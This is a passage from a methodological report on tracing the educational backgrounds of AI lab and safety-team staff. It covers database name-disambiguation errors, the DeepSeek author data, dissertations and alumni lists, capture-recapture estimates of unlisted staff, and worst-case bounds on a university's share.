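Name disambiguation can mistakenly merge two people's papers into one profile, so that a researcher appears to have attended universities they never did. It can also split one person's papers among several profiles, which can hide universities they did attend because the papers from their doctorate may be in a different profile from the ones they wrote at a lab.

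*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found an extreme merger, an OpenAlex profile for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications. One person would have to publish more than once a day for fifty years to reach that number. Splitting affects famous people too. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found the work of Claudia Goldin, a Nobel laureate in economics, spread across three profiles, even though OpenAlex's homepage suggested her name as an example search.

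*What It Costs to Trust a Source* (Porter, 2026) has the most recent error rates. Porter compared OpenAlex and a rival database, Dimensions, with the publication records of 30 research institutions. OpenAlex had split 35.1% of the researchers matched to it across multiple profiles, and Dimensions had split 19.6%. Merging different people into one profile is harder to measure, but Porter found 137,947 OpenAlex profiles that each spanned more than 40 institutions, compared with 4,166 in Dimensions. The OpenAlex profiles are only about 0.1% of its total, and most mergers would involve far fewer institutions.

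Porter works for the company that owns Dimensions, and the institutions' own records may favour Dimensions because some universities use it to find papers for those records. The comparison between Dimensions and OpenAlex therefore deserves more caution than the finding that OpenAlex makes many errors, which other studies support.

Split profiles are a particular problem for recent moves. Porter took papers that Dimensions had newly added to researchers' well-established profiles and found that OpenAlex credited 79% to the same person. Most of the others were in profiles that OpenAlex had created since November 2025. So a script that follows a known profile could miss the first paper someone publishes at a new lab.

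Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found a much lower rate of splitting. Of 900 scholars in China, 87 had several OpenAlex profiles and 72 had none. For 900 scholars in the United States, the figures were 54 and 108. They sampled people who had recently published in leading journals, whereas Porter followed university staff over whole careers, which give a database more chances to split a person's record.

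Databases are more likely to merge different people's records when the names are Chinese, partly because distinct Chinese names can look identical in the Latin alphabet. In Clarivate, a commercial database that Zhao and Chen also tested, 40 identifiers in the Chinese sample covered more than one person, compared with five in the American sample. Nearly all of the 30 institutions in Porter's study are in English-speaking research systems, so its rates may be too low for a list such as DeepSeek's.

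#### How the errors change a university's share

Let *p* be the true share of staff with a tie to a university, *s* the chance that the database misses a real tie, and *m* the chance that it gives a false tie to someone without one. The share in the data will be about

observed share = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*m*

Suppose a database misses 20% of the people who trained at a university and wrongly links 2% of everyone else to it. A true share of 30% then appears as 25%, and a share of 10% is almost exactly right because the errors cancel. But a share of 1% appears as 2.8%, so a university that trained one member of a lab's staff could seem to have trained three.

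In practice *m* is probably higher for big universities, because their names appear on more papers. Both error rates may be higher for staff with common surnames. An estimator who expects this should calculate the share separately for people with common surnames and people with rare ones, and compare the two.

### The odd entries in the DeepSeek data

Zegart and Johnston list every American institution in the histories of DeepSeek's authors. The list includes Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, as well as ORCID, which issues the identifying numbers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. It also includes a fuel cell manufacturer, a cancer centre in Houston, Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers.

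Some of these could be genuine, since people move into AI from medicine and engineering. ORCID and Creative Commons probably come from misread text, such as an author's ORCID number or a licence notice printed near the affiliation. Borrego and Urbano documented a similar error in an OpenAlex record that combined an author's university with institutions from the funding section and an unrelated South Korean drug company. They found eight false past institutions on Borrego's profile and 11 on Urbano's.

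The hospital and drug company affiliations are more likely to come from merged profiles. Among the Key Team members, Dejian Yang is listed with the British arm of Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies, and Jiashi Li with Hoshi University, a Japanese pharmacy school. The study counts both affiliations as international experience that these researchers brought back to AI, but it is at least as plausible that their profiles include papers by a chemist and a pharmacist with the same names.

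Names with only a first initial are even riskier. The study's long-stay group, people with five or more years in the United States, includes a "B. Zhang" with ties to the University of Southern California from 2007 to 2022. That name could match a very large number of researchers. OpenAlex audited its own mistaken mergers and found that about 17% involved people who shared a surname and first initial.

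The study also lists repeated moves between China and the United States for DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang. A profile that merged researchers with the same name would produce this pattern even if nobody had moved. If one Wenfeng Liang published in China in 2012 and 2016, and another in the United States in 2014 and 2018, a script would record three moves. This explanation is an inference from the entries, and checking it would require Liang's CV or the papers in the profile.

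Merged profiles could also affect the finding that authors with American ties were the most accomplished. A profile that combines two people has more papers, citations and institutions, so it is more likely to include an American institution. The 49 authors with American affiliations averaged 101 publications, compared with 61 for the whole pool. They also had ties to 65 American institutions, none shared by more than three people. Zegart and Johnston took this spread as a sign of broad contact with American research, but false matches would produce a similar spread.

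If the database had listed a false American tie for one in ten authors who had no real one, and had missed no real ties, the true number would be about 32 instead of 49. That would strengthen the study's main finding, because false foreign ties make people look less Chinese-trained than they are. Split profiles and unpublished foreign degrees make people look more Chinese-trained than they are. Most of DeepSeek's authors therefore quite likely trained in China, but the histories of particular people and the counts for particular American universities are much less reliable.

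In its 2026 update, the Hoover Institution reports that 31 people appear on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven must also be on the first five, so these should be the same 31 as in 2025. The 2025 study found that 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations, but the update counts ten. The update also gives their earlier median citation count as roughly 700, while the 2025 study printed 501. Some of them may have published from abroad in the meantime, but OpenAlex also revises its profiles constantly, so an estimator should save dated copies of the profiles, as with LinkedIn pages.

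### Checking the histories

The safest way to find a researcher's profile is to start from a paper that the person certainly wrote. For a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, an estimator can open one of the lab's papers in OpenAlex and follow the link from that author's name, rather than searching for the name and choosing among the results. The linked profile may still be wrong, but several checks can help catch errors.

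| Check | Sign of a merged profile | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Papers from before the person could have begun university | The database has the wrong year |
| Fields | Papers on proteins and on language models in the same years | Joint work between the fields |
| Co-authors | Two groups of papers with no co-authors in common | A change of field or university |
| ORCID | Several different numbers | The person registered more than once |
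| Institutions | Far more than a career could include | Misread affiliation text |

A single impossible date is weak evidence that a researcher's profile includes someone else's papers. When Zhao and Chen examined 463 papers in detail, OpenAlex and Clarivate gave different publication years for 162 of them. A run of papers from the 1990s under the name of someone who finished a doctorate in 2022 is much harder to explain as a date error.

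A profile with papers in unrelated fields may belong to one person who changed subject, as many safety staff have, or it may merge two people's records. Removing the physics papers from the profiles of Anthropic's early employees would have removed the evidence of where nine of them took their doctorates. Publication dates help to distinguish the two cases, because people who switch fields normally publish less and less in the old one, whereas a merged profile may continue in both for years.

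Shared co-authors help identify split profiles as well as merged ones. In its guide to auditing a profile, OpenAlex treats three or more shared co-authors as strong evidence that papers under similar names belong to one person, and one or two as much weaker evidence. Missing papers are usually in profiles with one or two works, which are generally safe to combine with the main profile. A large profile under the same name more often belongs to someone else. If both profiles are listed as authors on the same paper, they should belong to different people.

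An ORCID number is the strongest signal when there is one, but OpenAlex's *ORCID* reports that only about one profile in ten has one. Coverage is better for recent work, at about four in ten author entries since 2023. Publishers sometimes attach the number to the wrong person, and OpenAlex may merge people even if their numbers differ. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, described a paper on metal alloys whose author had the ORCID number of a protein researcher. Another user in that discussion found a Stanford dean merged with a medical researcher of the same name.

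How much checking is worthwhile depends on the purpose. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers, looked for people whose records had been split by wrong ORCID numbers and found 164 possible cases. Correcting all of them would have added at most 0.15% to the network's 83,035 collaboration links. But on a roster of 60 safety staff, two wrong profiles could double a small university's share.

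Finally, the estimator should check a random sample of profiles by hand against CVs, personal sites or dissertations. Only this check measures how often the histories are wrong. If five of 50 sampled profiles list a wrong university, the error rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 22%. The estimator should also correct every suspicious profile, but count only those in the random sample toward the error rate, because suspicious profiles are wrong more often than the rest.

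## Using dissertations, acknowledgments and alumni lists

A dissertation is the best public evidence of where someone earned a doctorate, because a university normally adds it to its collection only after accepting it. But the author usually finishes it before joining a lab, so it rarely shows where they work now. Alumni lists sometimes give both the doctorate and the current job, but whoever keeps a list decides whom to include and when to update it.

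### What a title page shows

The title page of Charlie Snell's dissertation, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026), is typical. It lists the university (Berkeley), the degree, the subject (computer science), the term (spring 2026) and the three academics on the committee that approved the work. The committee's chair, here Dan Klein, is normally the adviser. Jacob Steinhardt was an ordinary member, so crediting every committee member's research group would wrongly give his group part of the credit.

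The adviser and the year are less certain than the university. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, lists Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan as co-chairs and Pieter Abbeel as an ordinary committee member. But *Our People*, the staff page of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes all three as his advisers. With fractional credit, Russell's group would get half a person from the title page and a third from the web page.

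The same two sources give different dates. CHAI lists Hadfield-Menell as a student until 2020, a year before the dissertation, and Adam Gleave until 2023, a year after the dissertation *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022). A one-year difference is therefore no reason to suspect two people with the same name. Dates can also differ because of delays in writing up. The Berkeley graduate who blogs as danieltakeshi (2021) gave the dissertation talk in May and finished the text in August, although most students in the department apparently file within days of the talk.

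### Where to find dissertations

| Source | What it covers | What it leaves out or delays |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's technical reports | Electrical engineering and computer science | Doctorates from other departments |
| eScholarship, the University of California's repository | Dissertations from all its campuses | Text under embargo; many older dissertations |
| Stanford's digital repository | Stanford dissertations, mostly recent ones | Text under embargo; many older dissertations |
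| ProQuest, a commercial database | Many universities, especially in North America | Universities that do not submit; full text often needs a subscription |
| Mathematics Genealogy Project | Degree, year, title and adviser in mathematics and related fields | Anyone whose details nobody has sent in |

Berkeley's technical reports are convenient for tracing AI researchers, but a search of them would miss Vael Gates, whose Berkeley doctorate was in neuroscience. The reports also cover much besides AI. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a reposted list of the university's 2026 dissertations, includes one on power converters and one on an implantable imager for monitoring cancer treatment. The list gives advisers but not the graduates' jobs.

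An embargo keeps a dissertation's text private for a period, often because the author hopes to publish or patent something from it. The catalogue entry usually stays visible, so an estimator can confirm the degree but can't read the acknowledgments. If one university's students choose embargoes more often than another's, a search of full texts will miss more of its recent graduates.

The Mathematics Genealogy Project links doctoral students to their advisers, so an estimator can look up a professor and get a list of students to check. The database had 321,553 records in March 2025, but it draws on varied sources and anyone can submit an entry, so a student's absence means little. New entries can also take weeks to appear. In December 2015 the project was still processing submissions from a month earlier, and its usual backlog was three weeks.

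Official lists of graduates have delays too. On 8 September, Columbia University's *Dissertations Defended* (2026) published the names of people who defended in July. Someone who defended in July and joined a lab in August would have started work before being listed. The list is organised by department and includes astronomy and chemistry, which helps find safety staff who did not study computer science. University of Maryland's *Graduating PhDs* is quicker, because it names computer science students once the department has cleared them to graduate.

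### What acknowledgments add

A dissertation's acknowledgments, usually a page or two at the front, can reveal a research group, a funder, an internship or a mentor at a company, which the title page normally omits. They can also mention places where the author never took a degree. In a Stanford dissertation, for example, the author might thank two Berkeley professors for an introduction to machine learning. The author may have been a Berkeley undergraduate or a summer visitor, but a program that searched the text for "Berkeley" could mistakenly record a doctorate there.

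Acknowledgments that thank a mentor at a lab suggest that the author interned there or worked on a joint project. If another source shows that the author later joined the same lab, this earlier connection may explain how they were recruited. The acknowledgments alone don't prove that the author later worked there, since interns often go elsewhere.

Acknowledgments are also an incomplete record of who helped. Rose and Georg (2021), in *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics*, collected more than 5,000 acknowledgment sections by hand from papers published in six finance journals between 1997 and 2011. Most authors had informal help, and researchers tended to return it. Habits differed between generations, and women appeared in acknowledgments less often than comparable men.

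The network of thanks still predicted the later impact of researchers and papers better than the network of co-authors did, so acknowledgments contain information about working relationships even though they leave people out unevenly. Rose and Georg studied finance papers, and customs in AI dissertations may differ. For instance, a doctoral student has a reason to thank the whole committee, however much each member helped. Anyone using acknowledgments to find lab mentors should expect to miss some, possibly women more often than men, and shouldn't treat a missing name as evidence that someone had no connection to the student.

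### Two safety researchers and their doctorates

Trenton Bricken and Scott Emmons have both publicly described their training and their work at a lab. In MATS's *Trenton Bricken*, Bricken writes about working on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In Foresight Institute's *Scott Emmons*, Emmons describes working as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, focused on AI safety and alignment. Their profiles include many details normally found in a dissertation or its acknowledgments, and these details can prove different things.

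| Person | Statement | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken | PhD in systems biology from Harvard, with thesis title | Training at Harvard |
| Bricken | Thesis work in the Kreiman Lab | Training in that research group |
| Bricken | Support from a National Science Foundation fellowship | Graduate study; nothing about later employment |
| Bricken | Visiting researcher at a Berkeley neuroscience centre | Contact with Berkeley and perhaps a recruitment route, but no Berkeley degree |
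| Emmons | PhD at Berkeley, advised by Stuart Russell | Training at Berkeley, in Russell's group |
| Emmons | Co-founded FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit | A possible recruitment route, through contacts in the field |
| Emmons | Placement at Argonne National Laboratory in 2021 | Research experience; nothing about later employment |

The estimator should still look for both dissertations, because they are the researchers' own accounts. Bricken's is titled "Sparse Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks".

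The Krell Institute, which runs the fellowship, records Emmons's placement at Argonne in *Scott Emmons*. The record also confirms Berkeley, Russell and the years 2019 to 2023, but under "Degree(s)" it lists only two bachelor's degrees from the University of North Carolina. Probably nobody added the doctorate after the fellowship ended. A program that read only the degree field would miss his PhD and might list North Carolina as the place he trained.

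The sources also disagree about Emmons's job. CHAI and the Foresight Institute place Emmons at Google DeepMind, while MATS's *Scott Emmons* describes that job as the most recent past position. The past tense suggests the MATS profile is newer, so Emmons probably belongs on an earlier DeepMind roster but not on a current one. All three sources agree that Emmons's doctorate is from Berkeley.

### From graduates to labs

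Dissertation catalogues and graduation lists are natural starting points for forward tracing, which measures the share of a university's graduates who joined a safety group. Backward tracing measures the share of the group who trained at that university. If ten of a university's 200 graduates join a 100-person safety group, forward tracing gives 5% (10 of 200) and backward tracing gives 10% (10 of 100).

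If both methods find the same people, one share can be calculated from the other:

university's share of the group = share of its graduates who joined × (number of graduates ÷ size of the group)

In the example, 5% of the programme's 200 graduates joined a group of 100 people, so the programme trained 10% of the group (5% × 200 ÷ 100). A smaller programme might send four of its 20 graduates to the same group. It would have trained only 4% of the group, but 20% of its graduates would have joined it, and the second figure is more useful to a prospective student.

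The formula works only if the two counts cover the same period. A graduate who joined the group in 2023 and left in 2025 belongs in a count of everyone who ever joined, but not in a count of current staff.

#### Toronto's search for 10,886 graduates

Universities have traced their own graduates on a much larger scale. *The 10,000 PhDs Project* set out to find the 2016 jobs of all 10,886 people who earned a doctorate at the University of Toronto from 2000 to 2015. According to the university's *Employed and Engaged*, undergraduate researchers took the names from the student registry and looked them up in public sources, without contacting any of the graduates.

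The university reports that the team located 88% of the people on its list. University Affairs' *The 10,000 PhDs Project* gives 85%, a difference of about 330 people. Either is a high success rate for a search of public web pages. Because the team started with a complete list, it also knew how many people it had failed to find. An estimator who starts with a research group's alumni page doesn't have a complete list.

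The missing graduates can still affect the results. *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto* reports that 51% of graduates worked in post-secondary education and 26% were tenure-track professors. According to a University of Toronto fact sheet (2019), the employment figures exclude "the 12% of all found PhD graduates" whose sector was unknown. This phrase may loosely describe the 12% of graduates whom the team didn't locate. If it is literal, the percentages cover only 88% of the 88% located, or about 77% of all graduates.

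Professors are easy to find because universities list them online. If none of the missing graduates were tenure-track professors, the true share would be about 23% on the first reading and 20% on the second. Lab staff could instead be undercounted, since labs publish no full staff list.

In the example with 200 graduates, a search as successful as Toronto's would locate 176 and miss 24. If it found only six of the ten who had joined the safety group, the estimate would be 6 of 176, or 3.4%, instead of 5%. Counting the 24 missing graduates as unknown would give a range from 3% (6 of 200, if none of them had joined) to 15% (30 of 200, if all of them had), which includes the true figure.

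The university's 2022 follow-up, also published as *Employed and Engaged*, used LinkedIn and company websites to trace people who graduated between 2000 and 2021, and added postdocs. The published tables group people by employment sector and type of job, which would not separate safety researchers from other researchers at the same company.

#### A graduation list from Berkeley

Berkeley's AI research lab, BAIR (2026), published profiles of 37 new doctoral graduates in June 2026. Of these, 23 gave a next step, 13 were looking for work or collaborators, and one gave neither. The list is therefore not limited to people with impressive jobs. Four graduates named a frontier lab:

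| Graduate | Research | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa Dunlap | Auditing generative models | Research engineer, Anthropic |
| Niklas Lauffer | AI safety and reinforcement learning | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Hanlin Zhu | Reasoning in language models | Member of technical staff, OpenAI |
| Xiuyu Li | Language model agents and coding | Member of technical staff, xAI |

None of the four named a team. Lauffer's research makes a safety role likely, and Dunlap's makes one plausible. Zhu and Emmons shared an adviser, Stuart Russell, but that alone is not enough to put Zhu on a safety roster. Grace Luo, who studied how to interpret and control generative models, listed the next step only as "Research scientist in industry". The estimator should record all five as leads and look for later evidence of their roles.

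The BAIR list doesn't cover every Berkeley graduate who might be relevant. Julien Piet's 2026 dissertation on detecting misuse of internet systems appears in *Ph.D. Dissertations*, but Piet has no BAIR profile. Someone counting Berkeley graduates for a denominator should start from the dissertations and add jobs from BAIR's profiles.

#### A research group's alumni page

CHAI's page is harder to use because it covers many years and has never been updated all at once. Its alumni section includes 15 former Berkeley doctoral students. The page lists two of them as working on a lab's safety team, Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind and Sam Toyer at OpenAI. Michael Dennis and Olivia Watkins also work at those labs, but the page doesn't name their teams. The alumni section therefore suggests that 2 of the 15, or 13%, joined safety teams.

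At least four more people who joined labs' safety staff appear elsewhere on the page. Emmons is under "Affiliates". Micah Carroll, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein are still under "Graduate Students". The page also lists a student who started in autumn 2025, so someone was still adding people after Jenner and Treutlein had moved to labs.

Adding these four to the alumni would give 6 of 19, or 32%, but this is probably too high, because the estimator learned of their departures only through their lab jobs. Other students on the page may have left for jobs that attracted less notice. The page lists 20 current doctoral students, including three of the four. Counting all 20 gives 6 of 36, or 17%, which may be too low because some are still studying and could join a lab later. A better estimate would require checking what happened to each of the 20.

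A group's alumni list can include people who trained elsewhere. CHAI's includes Alex Turner, a former research fellow who now works on scalable alignment at Google DeepMind, but Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. An entry can also be inconsistent about a person's employer. The heading for Rosie Campbell lists a job at Eleos AI Research, while the biography below it places Campbell at OpenAI.

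Some groups publish complete lists with little information about each person. ISI's *Alumni* (2023), from an institute at the University of Southern California, has entries for graduates from 2025 with no thesis title, adviser or current position. These entries are still useful for forward tracing, because the denominator should include everyone the group trained. A list of only successful alumni would omit these people and could inflate the share who joined safety teams. If a group trained 30 people, six of whom joined safety teams, but listed only 15, including all six, the share would appear to be 40% instead of 20%.

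### People without a dissertation

Carroll, Jenner and Treutlein also illustrate the main weakness of searching for dissertations, which is that it misses people who started a PhD but haven't finished it. MATS's *Micah Carroll* describes Carroll as a member of OpenAI's safety team who is on leave from a Berkeley PhD. MATS's *Erik Jenner* says Jenner joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team in February 2025 and was "previously" a PhD student, but doesn't mention a degree. According to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*, Treutlein started a PhD at CHAI and has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic since 2024.

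A dissertation search would probably miss these three, but it should find Shah, Toyer and Emmons if they all filed theirs. It would therefore identify only half of the six people from CHAI who joined safety staff. Whether the three it misses count toward Berkeley depends on the rule for unfinished doctorates, but the estimator should at least record that they studied there. Otherwise they will look like people who never began a doctorate.

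Records made when students start a programme can help because they include those who later leave. The Future of Life Institute's *Johannes Treutlein*, an entry in a list of fellows, describes Treutlein as an incoming Berkeley student in the class of 2022 and names Russell as adviser. The entry is out of date about Treutlein's work but still correct about the start of the doctorate. Such lists cover only students who won funding, so they will miss many others who left early.

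Treutlein's MATS profile shows a possible recruitment route that a Berkeley record would not. Before starting the PhD, Treutlein took part in the 2022 MATS fellowship under the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, and the two wrote a paper together. The profile doesn't prove that the fellowship led to the job at Anthropic.

People who never started a doctorate are even harder to find in university records. CHAI's alumni section includes Cody Wild, a former research engineer with a bachelor's degree from Tulane and a master's from the University of San Francisco, who now works at Google. A dissertation search would not turn up these degrees, and Wild is on the page because of a job at CHAI. An engineer who went straight from a first degree to a lab would have no reason to appear on any research group's list.

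## Combining the sources and correcting for missing people

Even after a search of papers, profiles, databases and dissertations, some people on the roster will have no traceable education, and some safety staff will appear in no source. The first group can be counted, but the size of the second has to be inferred.

Suppose papers yield the names of 80 safety staff at a lab and public profiles yield 70. Fifty people are on both lists, 30 are only in papers and 20 are only in profiles, so the roster has 100 names. The estimator finds out where 80 of the 100 studied, and 24 of those 80 trained at University A. This gives University A a share of 30%, but only among people whose education was easy to find.

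### Estimating how many people are on neither list

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, capture–recapture, also works with two lists of people. Of the 70 staff with profiles, 50 (71%) also appear in papers. If papers name 71% of all the lab's safety staff, the 80 names in papers are 71% of the total:

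total = (names on first list × names on second list) ÷ names on both = 80 × 70 ÷ 50 = 112

About 12 people are therefore on neither list. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* explains the same reasoning but prints the formula with two terms swapped. That version would give a total of about 44 people here, fewer than either list contains.

The estimate of 112 depends on four conditions, and a staff roster can easily break all of them.

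| Condition | How it can fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other | Staff who publish are more likely to keep profiles | Too low |
| Everyone has the same chance of being on a given list | Researchers are easier to find than engineers on both lists | Too low |
| The estimator matches names correctly | Five people are on both lists under different names | 124 instead of 112 |
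| Nobody joins or leaves between the two searches | Ten people named only in papers have left the lab | 112 instead of 98 |

Matching errors matter because the overlap is the smallest of the three numbers and the formula divides by it. If the estimator misses five of the 50 people on both lists, the roster grows to 105 names, five of them duplicates, and the estimated total rises to 124. In *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000) estimated how often matches between lists of diabetics were missed, treating them like tags that fall off marked animals. An estimator can also gauge the rate of missed matches by rechecking a sample of the unmatched names by hand.

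Papers from 2025 and profiles from late 2026 describe different groups of staff, because people join and leave in between. In *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) found that half of the available workers on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, were replaced in about seven months. Staff at AI labs surely stay longer, but whoever makes the estimate should still confirm that everyone on each list worked at the lab on the date of the count before measuring the overlap.

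#### Why people who publish also have profiles

Published researchers often have an OpenReview profile or an online CV, while someone on a confidential project may have no recent papers and little or no online profile. This makes the overlap between sources larger than it would be by chance, so the formula underestimates the total.

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in cancer registries that compare death certificates with hospital records. Both sources are more likely to include severe cases, so mild cases can be missing from both.

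The table below shows how large the error could be. It describes a lab with 136 safety staff, split into researchers and engineers, whose lists have the same lengths and overlap as those in the example.

| | Staff | In papers | With profiles | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 72 | 60 | 54 | 45 | 3 |
| Engineers | 64 | 20 | 16 | 5 | 33 |
| All | 136 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 36 |

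75% of researchers and 25% of engineers have profiles, whether or not they have published, so the lists are independent within each role. But pooling the roles gives an estimate of 112 people, which leaves out 24 of the 36 who are on neither list. Almost all of those 36 are engineers, so a university that trains many engineers would be undercounted the most.

An estimator who knew each listed person's role could apply the formula to researchers and engineers separately, using each role's own overlap. This gives 60 × 54 ÷ 45 = 72 researchers and 20 × 16 ÷ 5 = 64 engineers, for the correct total of 136.

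The search method can also make the lists dependent. Looking up paper authors on LinkedIn is a good way to find their education, but those profiles can't serve as the second list, because every name on it would already be on the first. The second list has to come from a separate search, such as one for people who name the lab as their employer.

Appearing in one source can also make a person less likely to appear in the other. If the profile search mainly uses engineers' job titles, it will find few of the researchers who write papers. The overlap between the sources will then be too small, which makes the estimated total too high.

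#### Allowing for dependence

Sun and colleagues suggest setting limits on the dependence between lists instead of assuming that there is none. They measure it with an odds ratio, which in this example compares the odds of having a profile for staff who appear in papers with the odds for staff who don't. A ratio of 1 means that the lists are independent. With two lists, the formula becomes:

people on neither list = odds ratio × (only on first list × only on second list) ÷ on both

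In the example, the number of unseen people is the odds ratio times 12 (30 × 20 ÷ 50). A ratio of 2 gives 24 unseen people and a total of 124. A ratio of 3 gives 36 and a total of 136, as in the lab with two roles.

The two lists alone aren't enough to calculate their odds ratio, because it depends on how many people are missing from both. A third source can give a rough estimate. Suppose team announcements name 40 people, of whom 20 are on both lists, 8 only in papers, 6 only in profiles and 6 on neither. The odds ratio for this group is 20 × 6 ÷ (8 × 6), or 2.5. Applied to the full lists, that ratio would imply 30 people missing from both and a total of 130. With only 40 people, the ratio is very uncertain, and staff whom a lab names publicly may differ from the rest, but it is still better evidence than an assumption of independence.

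*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two common ways to relax the independence assumption. One is to measure relevant traits and assume the lists are independent only among people who share those traits, as in the calculation by role. The other is to collect three or more lists and model the dependence between them. Three lists can show how each pair overlaps, but estimation still requires an assumption about how all three interact.

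#### An attempt to count Iran's doctors

Capture–recapture has helped count professions that lack a complete register, though a study of general practitioners in Iran also shows its limits. *Estimate General Practitioners Active Supply in Iran* (Shokri, Akbari-Sari and colleagues, 2019) used three lists: 6,986 doctors from a hospital survey, 16,381 from the health ministry's staff records and 8,837 from a register of private offices. The national medical council had about 80,000 general practitioners on file, but many had emigrated, retired, specialised or moved into other work.

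Their preferred estimate was 53,630 active doctors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51,600 to 55,900. But the eight models they tried, each with different assumptions about dependence, gave totals from about 41,300 to 64,400. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the random error that the confidence interval measured.

The model that allowed every pair of lists to be dependent was chosen because it fitted the data best. But it has seven adjustable terms for the seven counts that three lists provide, so it can fit almost any data. Its good fit is therefore not evidence for its one remaining assumption, which concerns the doctors on none of the lists.

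The study also reports seeing 27,048 different doctors after removing duplicates, but subtracting its estimate of unseen doctors from its published total leaves about 32,200. The three lists together have 32,204 entries, so the calculation may have counted doctors on multiple lists more than once. Anyone making a similar estimate can catch this kind of error by checking that the number of different people seen plus the estimated number unseen equals the published total.

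#### People who could never appear

Capture–recapture estimates cover only people who had some chance of being on the lists. Stewart and colleagues estimated that a typical laboratory could reach about 7,300 Mechanical Turk workers. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2017) surveyed workers on the same platform for 28 months, received more than 85,000 responses from 40,000 people, and estimated that the platform had over 100,000 workers. The two estimates largely concern different groups, since the first covers workers whom one laboratory could reach and the second covers everyone who might take part in a long-running survey.

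A safety employee whose work is confidential and who keeps no public profile has no chance of appearing on either list in the example, so even a perfect calculation for everyone else would leave that person out. The estimate of 112 is therefore a likely minimum, unless there is evidence that people on one list are less likely to be on the other or that the lists contain people who have left.

### The widest possible limits

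The size of the missing group doesn't determine where its members studied. The economist Charles Manski has developed methods for working out what incomplete data can establish without assumptions about the missing part. The basic step is to split the share into two pieces:

share = (share among known people × fraction known) + (share among unknown people × fraction unknown)

Of the 100 people seen, 80 have a known education, and 30% of those 80 trained at University A, which is 30% × 80%, or 24%, of the 100. University A's share of all 100 is therefore between 24%, if none of the other 20 trained there, and 44%, if all of them did. The width of this range always equals the fraction of people whose education is unknown, here 20 percentage points.

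Adding the 12 unseen people gives limits of 24 ÷ 112 and (24 + 20 + 12) ÷ 112, or 21% and 50%. These limits assume the total of 112 is correct. If the lists depend on each other, the limits widen further.

| Odds ratio between the lists | People on neither list | Estimated total | Possible share for University A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 106 | 23% to 47% |
| 1 | 12 | 112 | 21% to 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 124 | 19% to 55% |
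| 3 | 36 | 136 | 18% to 59% |

The upper limit moves more than the lower one because the unseen people could all have trained at University A. The extremes are unlikely, but the records rule out a share of 10%, so we could reject that figure if someone had published it.

The limits also apply to one university at a time. The 20 unknowns could all have trained at University A or all at University B, but not both, so adding up the universities' upper limits would count the same missing people more than once.

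*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) recommends the midpoint of the limits as the single best guess when nothing is known about the missing people, because it minimises the largest possible error. Dominitz and Manski developed this rule for polls with two candidates, and it works badly for universities. The midpoint for University A is 34%, which gives it ten of the 20 unknowns. Giving ten universities ten unknowns each would assign 100 people when there are only 20. An estimator is better off publishing the limits and using evidence about the unknowns to choose a figure between them.

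### Why an ordinary confidence interval misleads

A standard 95% confidence interval for 24 out of 80 runs from about 20% to 40%. It measures sampling error, the chance variation from looking at a random sample instead of everyone. It summarizes the uncertainty here poorly, because the 80 people in the example are not a random sample. They are most of the staff, and they are in the data because their education was easier to find.

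Missing-data error arises when people who are hard to trace studied at different universities from those who are easy to trace. It doesn't shrink as the roster grows. Suppose the roster had 1,000 people, and we knew where 800 of them studied, including 240 at University A. The confidence interval would narrow to about 27% to 33%, but the widest limits would still be 24% (if none of the other 200 studied there) and 44% (if all of them did).

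Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, found that missing answers created much more uncertainty than sampling error in a survey that followed young Americans for years. The survey aimed to reach 6,812 people, and 5,556 gave their employment status in 1991. Of those who answered, 78% had jobs. Because of the missing answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, while sampling error moved each limit by only about one point. Statisticians had reached a similar conclusion in 1954 about Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour, but survey researchers later largely neglected this method of calculating limits.

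Election polls show how misleading the usual margin of error can be. Dominitz and Manski examined a 2024 *New York Times* and Siena College poll of 1,532 registered voters. The pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points, but only about 1.4% of the more than 113,000 voters they tried to reach had responded. Dominitz and Manski's formula, which assumes nothing about the people who didn't respond, gives a margin of about 49 points. Polls are usually much more accurate than that, but their accuracy depends on assumptions about nonrespondents, and the 2.8-point margin doesn't account for errors in those assumptions.

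### Applying the limits to DeepSeek's authors

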